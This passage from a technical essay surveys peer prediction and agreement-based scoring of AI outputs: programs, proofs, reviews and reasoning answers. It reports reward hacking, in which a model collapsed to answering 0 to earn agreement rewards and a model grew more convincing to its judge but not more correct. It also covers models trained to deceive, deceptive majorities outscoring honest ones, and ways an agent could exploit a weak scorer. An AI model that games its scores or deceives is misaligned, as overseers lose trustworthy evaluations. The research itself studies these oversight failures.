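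The problem may get worse as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

The model that does the scoring can share errors with the agents too. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge other models' answers without an answer key, and all nine favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a large Llama model 67 per cent. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the small Qwen model was right 41 per cent of the time and the Llama model 51 per cent. A critic or predictor may therefore reward an agent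 for a mistake even if that mistake is less clear in the peer's answer.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows how much a change of family can help. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both accept a given false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

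Across 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model accepts 20 per cent of false claims, the formula gives a 9.8 per cent chance that both accept a given false claim at the higher correlation and 8.2 per cent at the lower, compared with 4 per cent if their errors were independent. If each model accepted only 15 per cent of false claims, the chance would be 6.8 per cent even at the higher correlation. More accurate models from one family can therefore be a better choice than less accurate models from two.

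The measured benefit was even smaller, with a joint rate of 9.8 per cent within families and 8.9 per cent across them. These figures come from simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activations. With another type of classifier, the joint rate was slightly higher across families than within them.

### Finding errors without relying on agreement

Gorbett and colleagues also describe how to detect some shared errors without an answer key. The payer asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must have made the same error. In their tests, up to 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check alone could prove that at least 11 per cent were. But it would miss the errors of the two models that use the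 handbook, because both consistently call the same 20 unsafe drugs safe and deny that those drugs are unsafe.

If the payer can get some reliable answers, a stronger option is to have a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, check a random sample of the tasks, as Gao and colleagues suggest. When a model knows both the truth and what the handbook says, telling the truth earns it 0.5 against a trusted evaluator, and repeating the handbook earns 0.3. Against a peer that uses the handbook, the truth earns 0.3 and the handbook 0.42. If the payer uses peer prediction for the unchecked answers, she must check more than 37.5 per cent of the drugs for telling the truth to earn more than repeating the handbook.

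If she pays a flat amount for unchecked answers instead, honest answers earn more however rarely she checks, as long as finding the truth takes no extra effort. Gao and colleagues prove a more general result that allows for effort. Every suitable peer prediction mechanism they knew of needed at least as many checks as the flat payment did to make honest work the agents' best equilibrium. A flat payment only has to motivate each agent individually, whereas peer prediction also has to overcome the reward for agreeing with everyone else.

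## Agreement between programs and between proofs

Unlike reviews, programs can be run, and a payer who collects them needs to run them because a program's text is a poor guide to whether it works. Two correct programs for sorting a list can use different methods and share almost no lines, while one wrong character can break a program and barely change its text. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes 27 programmers who each wrote their own version of an anti-missile program. One typed *y*[*i*] instead of *y*[*j*], and this error alone made the program fail on 1,297 of a million test inputs. A score based on shared words or embeddings would rate the faulty and corrected versions as nearly identical. Correct proofs can also differ widely, with one using induction and another contradiction, and writing "<"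 for "≤" can invalidate either.

### Running both programs on the same inputs

The payer can run two programs on the same inputs and compare their outputs instead of their texts. This turns each long report into many short ones, so she can use Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment with inputs in place of photographs.

For example, the task might be to decide whether a number is prime, with inputs 1, 2, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 13, 15 and 20. A correct program answers yes for 2, 7 and 13. A second program also answers yes for 1, a common mistake. A third always answers no, which is the most common correct output. The first two programs match on nine of the ten inputs. There are 90 ways to pair the first program's output on one input with the second's output on a different input, and 45 of these pairs match. Each author therefore earns 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

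| Two programs | Match on the same input | Match on different inputs | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| One correct, one calls 1 prime | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| One correct, one always answers no | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Both call 1 prime | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Both answer yes for odd numbers | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

The program that always answers no earns nothing, although it is right on seven inputs. But two programs with the same mistake earn more than two correct ones, because their outputs are more evenly split between yes and no. Two programs that only check for odd numbers earn the most. The data-processing inequality doesn't prevent this, because both programs read each input and can compute the same easier property of it, just as graders can agree on the length of an essay.

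*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) adapts Correlated Agreement to train classifiers on labels that contain errors. Classifiers are programs that output labels, but nobody appears to have published a peer prediction mechanism with a proved guarantee for programs in general.

### Differences that testing misses

Testing two programs on ten inputs can't show that they always agree, and no general method can decide whether they do. Suppose program A returns 0 immediately, while program B runs an arbitrary program P on an input *x* and then returns 0. A and B behave alike exactly when P stops on *x*. A method that could always tell whether two programs behave alike could therefore tell whether any program stops on a given input, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

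The payer can still look for differences by running both programs on random inputs, but this finds rare differences slowly. The program with the wrong letter would pass 200 random tests about 77 per cent of the time. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses *symbolic execution*, which treats the input as an unknown and solves for a value that makes the two programs give different results. In one example, it found the list [0, 0, −1], for which one program returned 1 and the other 0. The search has a time limit, and programs count as equivalent if it finds no difference between them. On pairs with at least one correct program, its decisions agreed with the benchmark's tests 88 per cent of the time.

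### Choosing the inputs

Agents shouldn't choose the inputs, because they could pick ones that almost any program handles correctly. A separate test writer can have a similar incentive. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that rewarding a model for tests that all correct programs pass encourages trivial tests. The paper's method trains a programmer and a tester together, but still relies on tests known to be right.

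The payer can choose the inputs and keep them hidden until the programs arrive. She should include edge cases, such as 1 for a prime checker, but leave out inputs that the task doesn't allow. Given −7, one correct checker might answer no and another might stop with an error, and this difference shouldn't count against anyone. When Cho and colleagues restricted their search to the inputs that each problem allowed, its accuracy on pairs of programs rose from 72 to 87 per cent, but the accuracy of the programs they finally selected barely changed.

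If a language model writes the test inputs, it may overlook the same cases that it overlooked when writing the programs. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) defines the similarity of two programs as the average share of matching outputs over a distribution of tests. If that distribution contains no edge cases, a program that fails only on edge cases counts as identical to a correct one.

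### Voting with generated tests

Most work on agreement between programs aims to select a good program from many attempts by a language model. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same model to write the programs and the tests. Each test consists of an input and an expected output. Programs that pass exactly the same tests form a group, and the group's score is the number of programs in it times the number of tests they pass. In the paper's example, the task is to return the square of a number. Two programs pass the same three tests and score 2 × 3 = 6, while a third program passes a set of four tests that no other program passes and scores 1 × 4 = 4. CodeT selects one of the first two. A large group of programs that share a mistake can lose if the tests expose it, and a single program that passes many faulty tests can lose to a larger group.

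On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, a random program from an OpenAI model was correct 47.0 per cent of the time. Grouping the programs by their outputs and choosing from the largest group raised this to 55.1 per cent, and CodeT raised it to 65.8. On the much harder CodeContests problems, CodeT raised accuracy only from 0.7 to 2.1 per cent.

Cho and colleagues compared several ways of selecting one of ten programs. The table averages their results for seven newer models.

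| How the program is chosen | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 75.4% | 56.5% |
| Similar text and structure | 76.8% | 57.4% |
| Similar embeddings | 77.6% | 58.7% |
| The model picks its best attempt | 76.1% | 56.9% |
| CodeT | 79.3% | 61.1% |
| Symbolic search | 82.6% | 64.7% |
| Perfect choice | 87.3% | 70.4% |

Both methods that compare behaviour beat both methods that compare text. But the symbolic method first discards programs that fail the worked examples printed with the problem. Without this step, its accuracy drops by 4.4 and 4.0 percentage points, to slightly below CodeT's, and the largest group is mostly wrong in 215 cases instead of 113. Its advantage over CodeT therefore seems to come from a few answers known to be right.

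A simpler successor needs only inputs, not expected outputs. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (Launer, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) discards programs that crash on any input, then chooses the one whose outputs match the others' most often, counting each input separately. With 64 attempts by a small Qwen3 model on LiveCodeBench, this raised accuracy from 30.8 to 41.2 per cent. The inputs came from the benchmark, so the result doesn't show how well the method works when a model has to write them. *Semantic Voting* (2026) treats an error as another kind of output, so it doesn't discard a program for crashing on one input, but it groups programs together only if their outputs match on every input.

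Menet and colleagues prove that partial agreement is easier to measure than exact agreement. Two programs that agree on 90 per cent of inputs agree on all ten inputs in a random set only 35 per cent of the time. A yes-or-no check for identical behaviour is therefore very noisy, while the share of matches usually stays close to 0.9. The ratio of squared mean to variance is 90 for the share of matches and about 0.5 for the exact check. However, partial credit barely penalises a program that fails only on edge cases. The theorems apply to selecting programs and don't cover an author who writes a program to raise its score.

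Launer and colleagues also used agreement as a training reward. Average accuracy rose from 30.8 to as much as 36.9 per cent. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell in all four runs, from 48.9 per cent to between 44 and 47, though these falls are within the margin of error. They attribute the lack of further improvement to wrong programs that earned rewards by agreeing with each other.

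*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training the model on related practice problems instead of voting on the target problem. One copy of the model writes the practice problems, each with a reference program that supplies the answers, and another copy trains on them. On LiveCodeBench problems that the original model solved occasionally but less than 70 per cent of the time, this improved accuracy by 35 percentage points when no checker was available. It also beat majority voting at every level of checker quality tested. It did not help when the original model almost never found a correct solution.

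### Programs that fail together

CodeT assumes that wrong programs rarely agree by chance. Engineers relied on a similar assumption long before language models. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program and a majority vote decides each output, which works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson's experiment tested whether the versions do fail independently.

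Their 27 programmers were students at two universities who worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. After every program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers compared the programs with a trusted version on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and 23, including those six, were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, more than one would have failed on about 126 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

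Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result because of rounding. More than one programmer remembered that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is zero but forgot that this is also true at 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, since the specification was clear on these points. The shared faults involved programmers from both universities.

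This violates the peer prediction assumption that answers are independent given the task, if the task is defined as an input and its correct output. Defining the task more broadly, as Lu and colleagues do, could restore independence, but the payment would then reward mistakes that everyone tends to make on a given input.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and the original specification. The agents produced 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests. At least two programs failed on the same input for 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs used the circle through three points, but the task required the smallest circle containing them, which can be smaller. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly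 the same inputs. Each of these 87 pairs would look more consistent to a payer than a faulty program paired with a correct one.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a vote of three, although the typical single program made no errors. Knight and Leveson had also cautioned that voting could still be useful, even though their result showed it to be less reliable than the theory predicted. *CVeDRL* (2026) gives a formula for how many generated test suites a vote needs to select the correct program with high probability, but the formula assumes that the suites are independent.

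Differences in wording are a poor sign of independence. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied programs that 12 models wrote for 224 contest problems. Programs by different models looked less alike than programs by one model but still tended to fail on the same tests, especially edge cases. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct programs from 88 to 91 per cent, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Asking the models for unconventional solutions made almost no difference.

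### Final answers and first errors in proofs

When a mathematics problem has a numerical answer, the payer can compare answers and ignore the reasoning. Launer and colleagues note that voting on final answers works well in mathematics because correct reasoning leads to the same answer, while wrong reasoning tends to lead to different ones. The training method Peer-Predictive Self-Training also uses numerical answers. But an agent can reach the right number through two mistakes that cancel out. If the task is to prove a given statement, all agents end with that statement, so comparing conclusions is useless.

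The payer can instead give several checkers the same informal proof and ask each for the number of the first wrong step, or "no error". Their answers then come from a short list. Suppose checkers usually report "no error" 70 per cent of the time and "step 7" 3 per cent of the time. A checker who has found an error at step 7 expects her peer to find it with probability *q* and otherwise to report "no error". If the payment is agreement minus chance, she expects

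- *q* − 0.03 for reporting step 7, and
- (1 − *q*) − 0.70 for reporting "no error".

She earns more by reporting the error only if *q* is above 0.165. The payment therefore encourages her to report errors that other checkers have a reasonable chance of finding and to stay silent about the subtlest ones.

Careful checkers can also disagree about which step is the first wrong one. If step 3 misstates a lemma and step 7 applies it, one checker might blame step 3 and another step 7. The step numbers used as labels mean different things in different proofs, since step 7 may be the conclusion of one and a minor calculation in another. Correlated Agreement's guarantee would therefore apply only if the payer could make the proofs comparable and the checkers' signals had the same joint distribution on every proof. Even then, it would give only the checkers, not the proof's author, a reason to be honest.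 No peer prediction mechanism with a proved guarantee appears to exist for informal proofs themselves or for programs.

### Formal proofs

If the author writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program called the *kernel* checks every step and the payer needs no peer. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a Lean community blog post, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

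Their verification did use agreement between programs. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that independently written checkers accepted the proof. Knight and Leveson's results suggest that separate checkers could share a fault, but two of the checkers the communities used have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. *SemantEq* (2026) points out that a mismatch between the two becomes the main risk as automated provers improve. The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually safe case because experts had already examined its formal statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes that statement, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Two tools then confirmed that the new proof established exactly that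 statement, so the prover couldn't have replaced it with an easier one.

### Comparing independent formalisations

Most formal statements don't get this much attention, so a payer might ask two agents to translate the same informal theorem separately and compare the results. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) notes that honest translations can differ in names, structure and level of abstraction, so she can't compare their text. *ProofBridge* (2025) describes comparing Lean directly with prose as an unsolved problem, but comparing two Lean statements as manageable. The payer can use a prover to show that each statement implies the other.

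Logical equivalence is too weak a test, however. A prover can show that "There are infinitely many primes" and "2 + 2 = 4" imply each other by ignoring the assumption and proving the conclusion directly. If every theorem is true and the prover is strong enough, correct formalisations match across unrelated tasks as often as on the same task. Subtracting chance agreement then gives honest work a score of 1 − 1 = 0. A stronger prover makes this worse because it can prove more unrelated statements equivalent.

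*SemantEq* checks whether the proof of each implication actually uses the statement it assumes. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) compares the quantities in the two statements and the relations between them. Either check should stop unrelated theorems from matching, so agreement on the same theorem could again earn a reward. *AIProver* (2026) relies on language models instead, because whether a formal theorem matches an informal one is undecidable in general. Two different models each compare the candidate formal statement with a trusted formal version, then translate the candidate back into prose and compare the translation with the original informal statement. The candidate has to pass all four comparisons.

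None of these methods comes with a proof that honest translation earns the highest reward, and none can detect a misreading that both translators share. For example, suppose both agents use Lean's natural numbers to translate "Subtracting one from a whole number and then adding one gives the number back." In Lean, 0 − 1 equals 0 for natural numbers, so the two translations match but are both false when the number is zero. Evaluating them at zero would reveal the problem only to someone who knows what the original sentence was supposed to mean in that case.

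## Text scores under manipulation and in training

A payer can't run a review like code or pass it to a proof checker, so she depends on its score. In 2026, Xu and colleagues tested such scores by altering some answers and scoring them again. They used seven collections of texts: reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, two sets of student reviews, two sets of summaries and two sets of answers to questions. They compared scores based on shared information against grades from *direct judges*, which are language models that read each answer beside a reference answer.

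### Altering answers and scoring them again

Six of the alterations were degradations. Xu and colleagues replaced an answer with one to another task, deleted every other sentence, deleted every other sentence and had a model fill the gaps, had a model write a new answer from limited material such as a paper's abstract, compressed the answer to about a tenth of its length, or reversed its verdict. The other six were manipulations: rewording the answer, adding empty filler sentences, and making its opinions more favourable, less favourable, more hedged or more extreme. Some alterations did not apply to every collection (a news summary, for example, has no verdict to reverse), so there were 37 degradation tests and 30 manipulation tests. A score failed a degradation test if its average did not fall significantly, and a manipulation test if its average rose significantly.

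| Score | Failed degradation tests (of 37) | Failed manipulation tests (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims supported | 3 | 0 |
| GEM | 5 | 7 |
| Critic on whole answers | 15 | 0 |
| Direct judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 18 |
| Direct judge, GPT-5 mini | 5 | 19 |
| Direct judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 20 |
| Direct judge, GPT-4o mini | 10 | 26 |

The direct judges agreed best with human ratings, with correlations of up to 0.63 on student reviews, so a payer who looked only at such correlations would choose one of them. But their grades were easy to raise. Hedging every claim in the ICLR reviews raised Claude Haiku 4.5's grades by 0.59 standard deviations, and making student reviews more favourable raised GPT-4o mini's by as much as 1.74. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the critic in both of the scores that no manipulation raised. In those scores, it judged whether texts matched, and the payer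 subtracted the result for unrelated answers. The same model was therefore much harder to influence under that method than when it graded quality.

BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore agreed with people much less than the judges did. The table gives their rank correlations with human ratings.

| Score | Student reviews, first set | Student reviews, second set | Summaries | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
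| BLEU | −0.33 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| ROUGE | −0.24 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| BERTScore | −0.13 | −0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

All three ranked the first set of student reviews partly backwards. But on summaries, BERTScore did better than every information-based score, the best of which reached 0.21. Two good summaries of the same article have to share much of their content, which isn't true of two good reviews.

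The information-based scores also depend heavily on the formula that estimates the information. Xu and colleagues tried two ways of estimating total variation from split claims. On the second set of student reviews, the share-of-claims score had a correlation of 0.47 with human ratings, while the alternative had one of −0.40. In one version of the alternative, the critic estimates *r*, the factor by which the agent's answer changes the probability of the peer's claim, and the score is the average of ½|1 − 1/*r*|. An answer that strongly supports a claim (*r* = 8) earns 0.44 for it, while one that strongly contradicts it (*r* = 1/8) earns 3.5. If the ratios were exact, contradictions would be rare enough for the average to come out right, but the critic's ratings are rough, so the formula can reward an agent for contradicting her peer.

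### Passing a test by barely moving

A score that hardly responds to anything will pass every manipulation test, and the score from the critic on whole answers is nearly as unresponsive. The table shows how that score changed for ICLR reviews, in standard deviations with 95 per cent margins of error.

| Change to the review | Change in the critic's score |
|---|---|
| Replaced by a review of another paper | −8.98 ± 0.20 |
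| Half the sentences deleted | −0.21 ± 0.15 |
| Rewritten from the abstract alone | −0.12 ± 0.21 |
| Verdict reversed | −0.05 ± 0.14 |
| Compressed to a tenth | +0.01 ± 0.19 |

The critic almost always detects when two reviews concern the same paper, and little else affects its score. On medical answers, compression even raised the score by 0.34 standard deviations. An agent paid by this score has no incentive to manipulate her review or to write it carefully.

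Noise can also hide a gain. Rewording the ICLR reviews raised GEM's score by only 0.07 standard deviations. The critic's margin of error in the same test was 0.13, so the test would usually have missed a rise of that size in the critic's score. The share-of-claims score has smaller margins of error, mostly between 0.06 and 0.10, and it failed only three degradation tests. The lack of detected gains from manipulation is therefore much better evidence for this score than for the critic. Xu and colleagues suggest reducing the noise by repeating the critic's judgments and using more unrelated answers.

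Two features of the experiment make the manipulation tests easier to pass. First, when a model failed to produce an altered text after several attempts, the software kept the original, which pulls the measured change towards zero. Second, the reference in five of the seven collections was a trusted text, such as an instructor's review. The other two, the ICLR reviews and the second set of student reviews, used peer answers. GEM failed 6 of the 12 manipulation tests on those two collections but only 1 of the 18 on the others, so a payer who has only peer answers should expect a higher failure rate than the overall one.

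Most of GEM's failures share a pattern. On the ICLR reviews, its score rose when a model rewrote the opinions to be more favourable, less favourable, more hedged or more extreme. Opposite changes of opinion are unlikely to bring a review closer to the same peer answers, so the cause is more likely something the rewrites share, such as a clearer order or more typical phrasing.

Each of the three information-based scores failed to fall significantly on some of the answers written from thin material, and several judges preferred these answers to the originals. Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades for medical answers rose by 1.18 standard deviations when Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote new ones this way. Xu and colleagues count this as rewarding superficial text. But the original medical answers were also machine-generated, and a newer model could write a better answer from the question alone than an older model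 wrote with sources. Without human ratings of the new answers, it's hard to say how much of the rise was a mistake.

Every score was tested on the same fixed rewrites, and nobody searched for alterations that would raise a particular score. An agent, however, could try hundreds of drafts and keep the one that scored highest. Xu and colleagues recommend tests in which an adversary does this.

### Restoring a model trained to deceive

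Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on models that write misleading answers from scratch. For each question, every model in a group earns the estimated pointwise mutual information between its answer and each of the others', added up over the other models and, if there are several, over predictors. (The printed algorithm also pairs each model with itself, which would reward long and unusual answers. The proofs leave these pairs out.)

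The researchers collected 37,079 questions in 85 domains from tests of mathematics, science, law, reading and general knowledge. They rewrote multiple-choice questions to require free-text answers and used the known solutions only to check results.

For the training experiment, they first fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to restore that accuracy without correct answers. Four copies of the ordinary Llama model answered each question, one of them instructed to give a false but convincing answer. A predictor with only 135 million parameters scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question formed a pair. They trained the deceptive model on 120,000 such pairs with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely relative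 to the other.

The model recovered most of its lost accuracy. It recovered less when grades from a direct judge, even one with 7 billion parameters, replaced the peer prediction scores. The small predictor could not have solved many of these questions itself, so it must have used the answers to produce its scores.

However, the design made the task fairly easy, because three of the four copies were honest and the predictor mainly had to identify the answer that fitted worst with the rest. The preferred answers came largely from the ordinary Llama model, and training on them taught the deceptive model to behave as it had before it learned to deceive. The same training barely changed a Llama model that had never been taught to deceive, so it restored an earlier ability without adding a new one.

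The pairs were also fixed before training began, so the model could not try new answers and learn which ones the predictor overrates. Qiu and colleagues say the result suggests that peer prediction is robust against optimisation pressure, but this experiment applied little such pressure.

### Scores for single answers and whole subjects

A payer who rewards individual answers needs correct answers to score higher than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues measured the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness, using answers from four models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters.

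| Parameters of the scoring model | Peer prediction | Direct judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

If half the answers are correct and the scores in each half follow similar bell curves, a correlation of 0.19 means a correct answer outscores a wrong one about 61 per cent of the time. At −0.16, it does so only 41 per cent of the time.

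Qiu and colleagues attribute the low values to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome, which keeps the correlation low even when the score perfectly separates correct from incorrect answers. This explains only part of the shortfall, and it can't explain a negative correlation. If the scores followed a bell curve overall, perfect separation would give a correlation of about 0.8 when half the answers were correct and nearly 0.6 when nine tenths were.

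The results look better when averaged. Across domains, a model's mean score correlated with its mean accuracy at 0.50. The correlation was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.82 for biology and 0.75 for physics, but close to zero for the humanities. For general knowledge it was −0.56, so models scored higher in areas where they were less accurate. Larger Llama models also tended to score higher than smaller ones, which makes the averages useful for ranking models. They are less useful for paying an agent or training a model, which depend on the score of each answer.

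The method may suit mathematics because correct solutions share many steps. The score counts every token of the peer's reasoning as well as its conclusion. A general-knowledge answer may depend on a single name or date, and the surrounding text can be equally predictable whether that fact is right or wrong.

### Why a weaker predictor might work better

Qiu and colleagues found that peer prediction worked well with a predictor over 100 times smaller than the models it scored, while direct judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. The best peer prediction results often came from tiny predictors, although in theory an accurate predictor is preferable because its error limits how much an agent can gain by misreporting.

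They explain this by comparing the predictor to a juror. A witness adds little for a capable juror, who can work out most of the case alone, but a weak juror has to rely on the witness, so the witness's honesty matters much more.

This is compatible with the theory. A predictor that sees the question and can solve it can already predict much of what an honest peer will write, which is also why Lu and colleagues' synopsis has to leave out part of the item. This predictability shrinks the reward for honest information, so the predictor's own errors have more influence on which answer wins.

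The juror explanation would account for a strong predictor's scores becoming uninformative, but not for their favouring wrong answers, as the −0.16 shows they did. Several of the models in that test were small and presumably often wrong, so a wrong answer may have been better evidence of what a peer would write than a correct one. A strong predictor might pick up such shared mistakes more easily than a weak one.

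Size is also only one factor. In another test, two copies of one model answered each question, one honestly and one deceptively. The table shows how often the honest copy scored higher.

| Predictor | Copies of Qwen2.5 7B | Copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.1% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 44.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 80.3% | 74.3% |
| SmolLM 360M | 78.5% | 65.5% |

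The smallest predictors did best for the 7-billion-parameter copies, while the largest did best for the 1.5-billion-parameter copies, although it was nearly five times their size. The 3-billion-parameter predictor did worst in both columns. A payer therefore can't choose a predictor by size alone. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several on a small set of questions with known answers, so she still needs some ground truth.

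The theorem also does not explain why a tiny predictor succeeds. A 135-million-parameter model's error could be very large over hundreds of tokens, which would make the bound on an agent's gain from misreporting very loose. A loose bound leaves room for misreporting to raise an agent's score but does not imply that it will. The deceptive answers in these experiments were not designed to exploit the predictor's errors. An agent trying to exploit them could test drafts against a model this small with very little compute.

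### When deceivers make up half the group

Scores based on agreement might favour whatever most of the group says. Qiu and colleagues tested this by varying how many of four Llama copies were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as the predictor, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones. When two or three copies were deceptive, they scored higher than the honest ones, so judging honesty by score would have given the wrong result.

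With the 360-million-parameter SmolLM as the predictor, honest copies still scored higher than deceptive ones when two of the four were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. The researchers also measured how one copy's score would change if it switched between honesty and deception while the others stayed the same. By this measure, honesty scored higher overall even with three deceivers. This test is closer to the condition for an equilibrium, because an agent can change only its own answer. However, a payer deciding which answers to believe has to compare different copies, and deceptive copies can still score higher in that comparison when they are the majority.

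An honest majority of similar models can't explain all the positive results. In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues used three honest and three deceptive participants, one of each from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, and again found that smaller predictors separated the two groups better. The pattern also held for MisleadLM, which became deceptive through training on human feedback. But the deceptive participants did not coordinate their answers, and a group that agreed on one false story would be more predictable than models that each invented their own.

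### Using the score to set the size of an update

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, use a score of this kind without paying for it. Three small models answer a mathematics problem one after another, and each sees the answers before its own. The last answer, whose author has seen all the others, serves as the group's answer. Each earlier model then computes how much its own answer *y*ᵢ raises its log probability of the group's answer *y*:

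*r*ᵢ = ln Q(*y* | *x*, *y*ᵢ) − ln Q(*y* | *x*),

where *x* is the problem and Q is that model's own probability. The model trains on its own answer with weight 1/(1 + exp(*r*ᵢ/3)). An answer with a score of 6 nats gets a weight of 0.12, and one with a score of −6 gets 0.88. The last model trains on the group's answer at full weight, and the order of the models changes at random after each pass through the problems.

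A higher score therefore means a smaller update. The formula trains each model to repeat the answer it just gave, so the least useful answers receive the strongest reinforcement. An agent rewarded this way would have no incentive to be truthful, or even to agree with the group. Feng and colleagues, however, describe the large updates as corrections that bring a poor answer closer to the group's.

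Accuracy nevertheless improved. The table averages the results for Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 billion) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) and compares them with two simpler kinds of training.

| Problems | Before training | Trained on own answers | Trained on majority answers | Peer-predictive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimulEq | 15.6% | 15.3% | 15.6% | 18.6% |
| MATH-500, numerical answers | 26.0% | 26.6% | 26.2% | 28.1% |
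| MultiArith | 64.5% | 64.7% | 65.6% | 68.8% |

The gains of 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points are larger than those from the simpler methods, but they vary by model. On MultiArith, Llama gained nearly 8 points, while Gemma gained less than 1, well within the variation between training runs. All the models trained on the test problems, though without the solutions, so the results don't show whether the improvement carries over to new problems.

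It's also unclear how much the peer prediction score contributed. A model that answers last learns from an answer it wrote after reading two others, which could improve the model whatever the weights are. Neither of the simpler methods includes this step. A better test would keep the sequence of answers but make the weights equal or reverse them.

Feng and colleagues add a mathematical model of the training, in which the group's judgment starts out better than any single model, and each model improves as long as it lags behind. The equation for the group's judgment is

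d*v*/d*t* = β(1 − *v*) max *s*ᵢ,

where *v* is the quality of the judgment, *s*ᵢ is the ability of model *i*, and β is a positive constant. The abilities never fall in this model, so if even one model starts above zero, *v* rises to 1 and every model eventually becomes perfect. In the experiments, progress slowed or stopped within five passes. The equations assume that learning from the group always helps, so they are no evidence that it does.

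### Rewards that models learn to satisfy

Rewarding agreement directly has produced the failure that theory predicts for plain agreement. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model trained on science questions and rewarded whenever its answer matched the majority of its own attempts. The model learned to give 0 as its final answer to every question. In one example, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams of sugar, then answered 0. All its attempts agreed, so each earned the full reward. Subtracting the rate of agreement between answers to different questions would have removed the reward, because those answers were also all 0. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites several other reports of collapse in training without correct answers.

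A model rewarded by a judge can also learn to win the judge's acceptance without becoming more accurate. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write several answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems and then judge them without seeing the solutions. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94 per cent of the answers on a separate test set, up from 72 per cent, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20 per cent. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between acceptance and accuracy did not widen, so the judge's reward had caused the widening.

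The experiment deliberately kept accuracy low by asking for answers in a format that suppressed reasoning. A judge can overstate accuracy only by accepting wrong answers, so the gap can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When the model reasoned at length and was right 84 per cent of the time, the gap was only about 9 percentage points. The effect also appeared in only three of five training runs with a Gemma model.

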